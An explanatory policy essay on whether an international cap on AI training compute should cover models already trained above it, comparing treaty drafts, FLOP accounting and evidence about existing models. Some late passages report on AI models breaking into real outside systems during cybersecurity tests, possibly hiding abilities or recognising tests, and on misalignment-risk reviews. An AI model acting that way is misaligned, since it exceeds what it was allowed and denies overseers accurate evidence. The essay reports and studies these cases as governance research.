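# Should an international cap on AI training compute apply to models already trained above it?

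## What a training-compute cap is, and which models already exceed one

A training-compute cap forbids training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Several groups have proposed international treaties built around such a cap to slow or stop the development of more capable AI, especially superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would set the cap at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

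Developers passed that figure years ago. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much computation, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Many existing models would therefore exceed a cap of 10²⁴. The treaty's drafters have to decide what happens to these above-cap models, which developers trained before the cap took effect with more computation than it allows.

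### Measuring a training run

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. FLOP measures a total and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the compute in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through the case of one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single chip would need about a century to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

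Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training is any further training after that, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. A single answer uses very little compute, but a popular model gives so many that their total can exceed the compute used to train it. Some developers release open weights, which means they publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. They cannot recall the copies afterwards.

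For most language models a rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the model, and working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. The rule is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, puts the factor between 5 and 8.

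DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good worked example because its developer published the figures. It has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only a fraction of the parameters, about 37 billion, is active for any one token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report whose developers did their sums by the European Union's accounting method, counts only the active ones. On that basis:

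6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses a similar figure for DeepSeek-V3, 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about three times MIRI's proposed limit. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters instead would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times higher. A treaty that sets a limit in FLOP therefore also needs to specify how to count them.

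If a developer keeps its parameter and token counts secret, an inspector can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. One post-training run in *Thomson* used 16 chips for just under three hours at 30% of peak, or about 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a tiny fraction of any of the proposed caps.

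People disagree about whether post-training should count towards the total. The EU's AI Act includes it, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out, arguing that it usually adds around 1% to pre-training compute (14% in the largest case they knew of) and that many developers repeat it on the same model. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. These figures date from 2024, before long reinforcement-learning runs became common, and the 1% is probably too low for the newest models. Whether post-training counts matters when drafting a cap because anyone who can still run an above-cap model's training code can continue training it.

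### Why drafters count compute

The drafters are worried about what a model can do, which FLOP do not measure. But a cap has to apply before the training run starts, when there is no model to test. A developer knows in advance how much compute the run will use, since it must plan the run and book the chips.

Compute also roughly tracks capability. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters, and its abilities tend to rise. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. They also note that cheating is hard, because a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that advocates a "pause button"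 for AI, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

The link between training compute and capability is quite indirect. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills can arrive in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and that performance leapt at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. (Some researchers think that such jumps come from the way the tests are scored.) A later model can also be more capable than an earlier one while using less training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, makes this possible. As a result, a fixed cap allows stronger models each year.

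Developers can also use less compute in training and more at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, suggests that a capability might require 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative and were not measured, so the hundredfold gap is best read as a guess about what is possible.

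Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Better evidence, such as capability tests, should then determine what the developer must do. They accept precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, so long as regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. A cap relies more heavily on the threshold, because compute alone determines whether a model complies.

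A FLOP count is a blunt measure, but there is a decent case for using it on future training runs, because no better measure is available before they start. Evaluators can directly test models already trained above the cap, though tests do miss things, so drafters have much less reason to rely on a FLOP count when deciding what happens to those models.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

The compute thresholds that governments have adopted are not caps. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may then keep selling it. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 (European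 Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

The American equivalent was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Neither instrument prohibited training above its threshold. The order required developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on returning to office.

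A reporting threshold is easy to apply to existing models because their providers can file the paperwork late. Developers cannot comply late with a cap, because it forbids training, and a model above the cap has already been trained. The thresholds adopted so far do not show how to control use either, since *Beyond Training* finds that the EU and US instruments do not address inference. A treaty that only bans large training runs would therefore leave every existing model in use by default.

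*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight treaty proposals and finds that only some specify a compute threshold. The lower the threshold, the more existing models the drafters have to deal with.

### How many models are already above the line

No complete register of models by training compute exists. Scher and colleagues put the number above 10²⁴ FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, many of them with open weights. At about the same time, Epoch AI searched recent releases, leaderboards and download charts and found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that were probably below that level but that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number above 10²⁶ FLOP at two as of April 2025. Epoch AI's list from a little later also gives numerical estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for two models, xAI's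 Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶, which Epoch AI labels "speculative").

All of these counts are well over a year old, and the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Projections are therefore a better guide to the present. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months.

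| Training compute | Models above it, newest count (all estimates) | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100, mid-2025 (Scher and colleagues) | – |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, with 22 more uncertain, mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2, mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | about 30 by the start of 2027 (Epoch AI) |

The estimates are less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI marks only nine of its 33 models as "high-precision". For many of the others, the developer disclosed too little, so Epoch AI inferred the compute from evidence such as cost, hardware or scores on standard tests. When it tried the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing it above the EU's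 threshold of 10²⁵. Treaty drafters would therefore need developers to declare their figures, and some way of checking the declarations, rather than relying on a list like this.

A treaty would also need to define what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so its list has a single entry for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built by post-training V3. It also leaves out the fine-tuned variants that anyone can make from an open-weight model and publish. If a treaty counted each version separately, the list would be far longer and would keep growing.

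Fewer known models would exceed a higher cap. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times MIRI's proposed limit, but it would fit under a cap of 10²⁷. However, training compute is growing fivefold a year, so some developer has quite possibly passed 10²⁷ already without publishing the figure. A cap set above every existing model would also allow training runs larger than any on public record, which most advocates of a cap want to prevent.

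### The choice

Drafters can treat a model already trained above the cap in one of three ways. They can let people keep using it after the cap takes effect, which lawyers call grandfathering. They can allow its use on conditions, for example that nobody trains it further. Or they can require its withdrawal from use, whether or not anyone destroys the weights. In each case the treaty also needs a cut-off date by which a developer must have trained a model for it to count as existing rather than new. Without that date, inspectors who found a model above the cap could not tell whether it was an old model or a violation.

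## Settle what the cap is meant to prevent

The right choice among these treatments depends on what the drafters want the cap to prevent. Supporters of a cap have at least three aims. Some want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Some want to keep AI from becoming more capable than it is now, at least for a while. Others think today's models are already dangerous and want to reduce that danger. All of them could sign a treaty with the same FLOP limit and still disagree about how to treat existing models above it.

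A drafter who wants only to prevent superintelligence can accept existing models, since none of them is superintelligent. But somebody might use one to build a superintelligence, either by training it further or by applying it to AI research. The natural rule is to allow the models but restrict their further training and their use in AI research. How strict the restrictions need to be depends on what the models can do, a factual question that drafters can't settle by stating the cap's purpose.

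If the cap is meant to freeze capability at its current level, models already trained above it need not be withdrawn, since withdrawing them would push capability below that level. But a freeze has to control more than new training runs, because developers can also improve old models with further training, better tools or more inference. Drafters would also have to decide whose most capable models set the level. OpenAI has an internal model that predicts text better than anything it has released, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's figures. If a treaty left that model in place and OpenAI then released it, the public would gain access to more capable AI without anyone breaking a rule about training.

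If the cap is meant to prevent harm from existing models, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, drafters would have to restrict or withdraw those models, because a ban on new training runs wouldn't affect them. But the cap would be a poor way to choose which ones. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might be harmless, while a specialised one trained with a tenth of that might be dangerous. A list of dangerous models would probably include some below the cap and leave out many above it.

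### Two drafts with the same limit

Two treaty drafts set their cap at 10²⁴ FLOP but treat existing models in opposite ways. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require each state to prohibit the civilian or military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the limit. The draft doesn't define these five words, so readers have to give them their ordinary meanings.

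| Word in Miotti's Article II | What a ban on it covers | Effect on a model trained before the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Building a system, including training it | None on the finished training run, but probably blocks further training |
| Deployment | Putting a system into service | Blocks a launch, and probably ends a service already running |
| Transfer | Selling, sharing or publishing a system | Ends sales and downloads of the weights |
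| Possession | Holding a copy | Requires the developer, and anyone who downloaded open weights, to delete them |
| Use | Running a system | Ends inference |

Only the ban on development applies mainly to future models. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty does not normally bind a state in relation to acts completed before it came into force, such as a training run that ended in 2025. Possession and use are continuing acts, however, so a state that let a company keep running an above-cap model would be allowing a prohibited use every day the model ran.

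None of the substantive articles in Miotti's draft exempts existing models, and GPT-4 was already over the limit in 2023. Read literally, the draft therefore requires developers to withdraw models like it. Taking a model out of service and storing the weights offline would not be enough, because the developer would still possess it.

Miotti may not have wanted this result. The paper's abstract describes the cap as a ban on development, and its summary of Article II mentions only an agreement "not to develop" systems beyond the limit. According to the preamble, nobody should create human-level AI or superintelligence until the international community is confident of controlling it. A ban on training would serve that purpose. But the preamble also lists human misuse among the risks, and under Article IV states should be able to stop the spread of a dangerous model, for example by cutting off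 the interface through which customers' software reaches it. These passages fit a wider purpose that includes preventing danger from models already in service.

The wording may be so broad because the draft is partly modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Miotti. That treaty bans keeping and using chemical weapons as well as making them, because a stockpile is dangerous whether or not anyone adds to it. Supporters of a cap disagree about whether the same is true of an AI model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a drafter who copies the five words takes a side. In a dispute, a government that wanted to keep its models could cite the abstract, while a rival could cite Article II. The rival would have the better case, since treaties are interpreted first by the ordinary meaning of their terms.

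Miotti did not need such broad wording to deal with dangerous models. Another paragraph of Article II prohibits the development and use of human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, regardless of compute. That paragraph would already cover an existing model that turned out to be highly dangerous. In practice, the five words add the withdrawal of above-cap models that are not highly dangerous.

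The cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement applies to training. Under Article IV, each party agrees to "ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds", and the main threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Inference leaves the parameters unchanged, so the ban doesn't cover it, however large the model is. The definitions cover existing models only when they are trained further, which counts as post-training and has its own, lower limit. A companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, says "People are allowed to continue using models created before the agreement", including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

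Article I of the draft does use the word "deploy", but applies it to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence, for legal purposes, as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An existing model that met this definition would lose its protection, but proving that it did would be hard. For new training, the draft avoids this problem with a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. No similar presumption covers a model trained lawfully before the agreement that later proves more dangerous than expected.

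The drafts also count operations differently, so their limits are not quite equal. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and on a literal reading those operations would not count. Scher and colleagues have the safer definition to copy, which counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

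Older arms treaties show the same link between purpose and wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads and left existing ones alone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 were meant to reduce existing forces. The naval treaty made its parties scrap dozens of large warships, and START made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

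Scher and colleagues cite both of these reduction treaties to show that states have accepted limits below what they already had. The treaties do show that, but those states also gave up what exceeded the limits, which the MIRI draft does not require of anyone. The draft combines the low ceiling of an arms-reduction treaty with the forward-looking ban of a test treaty. Scher and colleagues write that they combined the two because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps an existing threat contained, while their draft is meant to prevent one from ever existing.

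### Stopping superintelligence and stopping at the frontier

It may seem odd to let people use a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while forbidding anyone to train a new one with a fiftieth as much. MIRI explains this by distinguishing two goals for a compute threshold. One is to prevent superintelligence. The other is to prevent any advance past the current AI frontier. Someone worried about job losses might favor the second goal, since even a slightly better model could put more people out of work. That person would want a threshold too low for anyone ever to train a model more capable than those made before the agreement.

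MIRI's main goal is to ensure that nobody trains superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes that the danger level lies above the best existing models but does not know how far above, so it recommends keeping new models below today's frontier. It compares this to braking when driving through fog towards a cliff.

This is why old and new models are treated differently. People have run the existing models for months or years and know something about what they do. Nobody can test a new model until it exists, and MIRI argues that by then it may be impossible to contain.

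The choice between the two goals makes a practical difference once algorithms improve. Grok 4, for example, used about 500 times as much compute as the cap would allow. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the time *t* in years before a model trained at the cap could match Grok 4 is given by:

3ᵗ = 500, so *t* = ln 500 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years

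MIRI adds that the recent trend looks much faster. If the annual improvement were tenfold, a capped model would match Grok 4 in 2.7 years. Both estimates are rough, because an average rate of improvement may not hold at the very top of the range. For someone who wants a freeze, the cap fails at about that point, unless its administrators lower it or algorithmic progress slows. Someone who wants only to prevent superintelligence could conclude that the treaty was working even after a capped model overtook Grok 4. The MIRI draft also restricts AI research, partly to delay that date.

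MIRI's draft agreement permits continued use of existing models because Scher and colleagues believed that no model in 2025 could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development. Once somebody has trained such a model, they write, governments must control inference as well as training. MIRI had some doubts even in 2025. It noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and it had heard anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up AI development inside the companies.

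MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, and people may go on using any large model trained in the meantime. But the judgement that existing models were safe enough was about the models of 2025. A drafter who borrows MIRI's rule at the end of 2026 needs to make that judgement again for the models of 2026, and once more at the cut-off date.

### Limits pegged to the frontier of their day

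Some proposals avoid the question of models already above the cap by setting it at or just beyond the frontier. The best-known early example is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, and it urged developers to use the time to make existing systems safer and more reliable. Thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused.

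The letter gave no way of measuring whether one system was more powerful than another. OpenAI suggested a possible measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pre-training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The score is called log-perplexity or loss, and a lower one is better. To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model a text that it did not see in training, records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next, and takes an average over all *N* tokens:

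log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69, which is within the range of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 where Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities to appear. The post proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI staff quickly described this as less than a specific proposal.

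The purpose here is pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given capability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made a similar case two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and expects that progress will still seem fast. Pacing is a milder aim than a freeze because existing models can stay in use, and so can somewhat better ones if they do not arrive too soon.

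A limit just ahead of the frontier will not stay ahead of it for long. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a sample of the company's own code. They found that the scores had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's models would take eleven months to go from 0.7 to 0.68 at the slower rate, but less than seven weeks at the faster one. A treaty takes far longer than that to negotiate. Unless the developers held back voluntarily in the meantime, several would probably have models beyond the limit by the time it took effect, and the drafters would again have to decide what to do about existing models.

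If the cap is meant to pace or freeze development, a limit on loss has one advantage over a limit on compute. A developer that finds a way to reach the same loss with half the compute could train a better model under a compute cap but not under a loss limit. However, loss measures only the results of pre-training, and OpenAI's record shows how much that can miss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on this measure, although OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which may have distorted the comparison. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. If the laboratories had adopted the 2023 letter and interpreted "more powerful than GPT-4" as "with a lower loss than GPT-4", they could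 have built something close to GPT-5.2 without breaking their promise.

Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models with open weights. Among those that reason before answering, performance at a given loss still improved over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies' closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if a cap pushed developers to focus entirely on post-training.

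The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has published the most detailed critique. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in which developers agree not to train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even smarter AI despite the limit. If they are right, existing models are the weak point of a freeze based on loss, and a rule that lets people keep them must also cover further training.

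They also worry that companies would cheat by making a model's score worse without making the model less useful. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing one, and a single such token in the test text would make its loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler version. The temptation would be different for an existing model, because a developer that had already crossed the limit would gain by making its model appear to be under it.

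The remaining objection is that a limit on loss still lets a company discover better training methods, though not use them in a model that would cross the limit. The unused discoveries accumulate, and Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal them, or that capabilities could jump when the limit ended. They call this accumulation an overhang and point out that almost every way of slowing AI down creates one. A compute cap without research restrictions would create one too, as would a rule that temporarily kept a finished model off the market.

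Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think a reasonable third party could run the tests, developers could improve the standard over time, and a limit on algorithmic progress would make the proposal much better. Davidmanheim is less favourable, arguing that any limit on pre-training alone is insufficient, and would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

Davidmanheim also raises a fairness problem that a treaty would have to solve. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Anthropic's models therefore get a lower loss per token and would appear closer to a common limit on loss. Measuring loss per character would remove most of this difference, but the parties would need to agree on that measure before they agreed on a number.

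### Limits on running models as well as training them

A cap can also apply to inference, in which case it covers existing models from the first day. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) proposes initial caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. The second figure is about the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip at the time. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

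The cap's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre argues that governments must prohibit some development, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, but should manage the powerful general-purpose systems that already exist. The limit on running speed serves the same purpose. It might stop a company from running an existing model on a vast cluster of chips to do AI research around the clock, which a training cap would not prevent.

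When Aguirre set the training cap in March 2025, no model exceeded it, so the essay did not need a special rule for models already above the cap. But its table of risk levels prohibits both training and deploying any model that exceeds either cap until an international agreement lifts the cap, with no exception for older models. If a developer has passed 10²⁷ FLOP since then, this rule could require it to withdraw its best model.

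Aguirre's method of counting makes a model's age irrelevant in any case. The cap applies to the total compute behind each output, which includes preparing the data, training the model, fine-tuning it and generating the answer. If a small model learned from a large model's answers, the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with another 2 × 10²⁶. Neither training run exceeds 10²⁷, but the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, so the cap prohibits running it. Every answer is a new output, so a model has to satisfy the cap each time somebody uses it. A model trained before the cap would be exempt only if the drafters added a cut-off date.

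Aguirre concedes that a compute cap, unless it were quite low, would probably not prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society. To address that danger, Aguirre relies on legal liability and on rules triggered by a model's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model strong in two of the three would need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low, before deployment. Drafters who want both to prevent superintelligence and to reduce present danger could similarly use a FLOP limit for new training and capability tests for models already in use.

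### Which event would show that the cap had failed?

Drafters can find out whether they share a purpose by asking one another which events would show that the cap had failed. It helps to discuss events that only some supporters of a cap would count as failures. All of them would count "somebody builds a superintelligence," so that answer wouldn't reveal a disagreement.

| Event after the cap takes effect | If the purpose is to prevent superintelligence | If it is to freeze capability | If it is to reduce present danger |
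|---|---|---|---|
| A new model, trained within the cap, outperforms every earlier one | Not a failure in itself | Failure | Failure only if the model adds to the danger |
| Criminals use an above-cap model from 2025 to make a weapon | Not a failure | Not a failure | Failure |
| A developer trains an above-cap model further and makes it much more capable | A warning, and a failure if it leads to superintelligence | Failure | Failure if the model becomes more dangerous |
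| Ten years pass with the same models in use and no better ones | Success | Success | Failure if those models were dangerous to begin with |

The uneventful decade is the most revealing case. A delegation that would call it a success can accept leaving above-cap models in place, and negotiators can move on to the conditions for doing so. A delegation that would call it a failure wants some or all of those models withdrawn, and a ban on new training will not satisfy it, however low the cap. If delegations disagree, they should settle the matter before drafting the clause on existing models. They should then write the result into the preamble, because later interpreters will read the treaty's terms in light of its purpose.

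## Test the case for leaving existing models in place

The case for letting people keep above-cap models rests on five premises:

1. A cap guards against models that nobody can assess in advance, whereas researchers can study an existing model directly.
2. The limit includes a safety margin, so a model can exceed it without being dangerous.
3. Nobody can recall open weights.
4. Withdrawal would cost users and companies a great deal.
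5. Inspectors can check that nobody is training a new model more easily than they can police what people do with an old one.

The case for leaving existing models in place depends mostly on whether they are safe enough to keep. If one of them could help someone kill millions of people, the expense and difficulty of withdrawing it would affect how governments did so, but would have little effect on whether they should try.

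### What researchers can learn from an existing model

Evidence about a model builds up after its release. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the argument was poor because Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the release, namely METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A developer can't offer this kind of evidence about a model it hasn't trained yet.

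Tests are less good at showing the most a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR relied on other evidence, including the trend across earlier models, to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. By November, the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, adds that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

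Records of real use have gaps too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so the evidence had been in the company's own files for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case doesn't overturn METR's verdict on Opus 4.6, which concerned a different risk.

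The premise still holds when comparing old models with new ones, but it offers much less support for leaving in place a model finished the week before the cut-off date. A drafter who relies on this premise should therefore consider how long and how widely people have used a model, as well as when its training ended.

### What exceeding the limit implies

MIRI left a wide safety margin when it chose its limit, so it doesn't expect a model just above the limit to be dangerous. The limit is far below frontier models that MIRI said "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense".

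The comparison with a bridge fails because the engineer knows the bridge can hold fifty tonnes, while MIRI doesn't know where the danger starts and calls even its own limit a gamble. A model trained with 500 times the permitted compute might be well below the true danger level or close to it. So the safety margin removes one reason for withdrawing a model, but doesn't show that the model is safe. Showing that requires evidence about the models themselves, and MIRI's statement is more than a year old.

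The best recent evidence comes from METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

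METR's assessment of Anthropic's best models of July 2026 supports the safety-margin premise. METR judged the risk from them to be low, although their training compute was very probably far above MIRI's cap. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, is already 150 times the cap.

METR's reason was limited capability, which is a fairly durable reason for keeping an old model because it would still apply if a thief stole the weights and removed the safeguards. The model's abilities also stay roughly the same unless somebody trains it further or gives it better tools. But METR's finding doesn't support keeping the next model, so a treaty with a cut-off date of July 2026 could draw on it, while one with a cut-off date in 2028 would need a new finding.

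The review also covers only one company and one kind of risk. It does not examine criminals' use of a model that works as its developer intended, or models from OpenAI, Google, xAI or the Chinese laboratories. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, though it did neither.

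METR followed with a more thorough assessment in November, for which it had access to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic also raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first report and its second, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers.

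So the premise was still reasonably well supported in the summer of 2026, at least for Anthropic's models and the risks METR examined. But the margin is shrinking, and a drafter shouldn't assume it will remain when a treaty takes effect.

### Why ban a weaker new model and allow a stronger old one?

MIRI's rule would let xAI keep selling Grok 4 but bar a start-up from training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's reason is that nobody can test a new model until it exists, but this may seem a weak reason when the new model would be so far behind Grok 4.

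But the start-up's model is only sure to be weaker if the start-up uses today's methods. Suppose it trains the model two years from now with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and compare it with an old model that took 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the new run will be equivalent to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, and the new model will be well behind the old one. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the run will be equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the new model will be ahead. Inspectors couldn't know beforehand which would happen, so a rule that permitted any new model weaker than the best old one could only be applied after somebody had trained the model.

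Evaluators can work through the finite list of models trained before the cut-off date, but permission to train at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to any number of future runs, each of which could turn out more dangerous than expected. If a new model really would be weaker, the public loses little by going without it, since a stronger one is already available. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body make exceptions, even above the cap, for special uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

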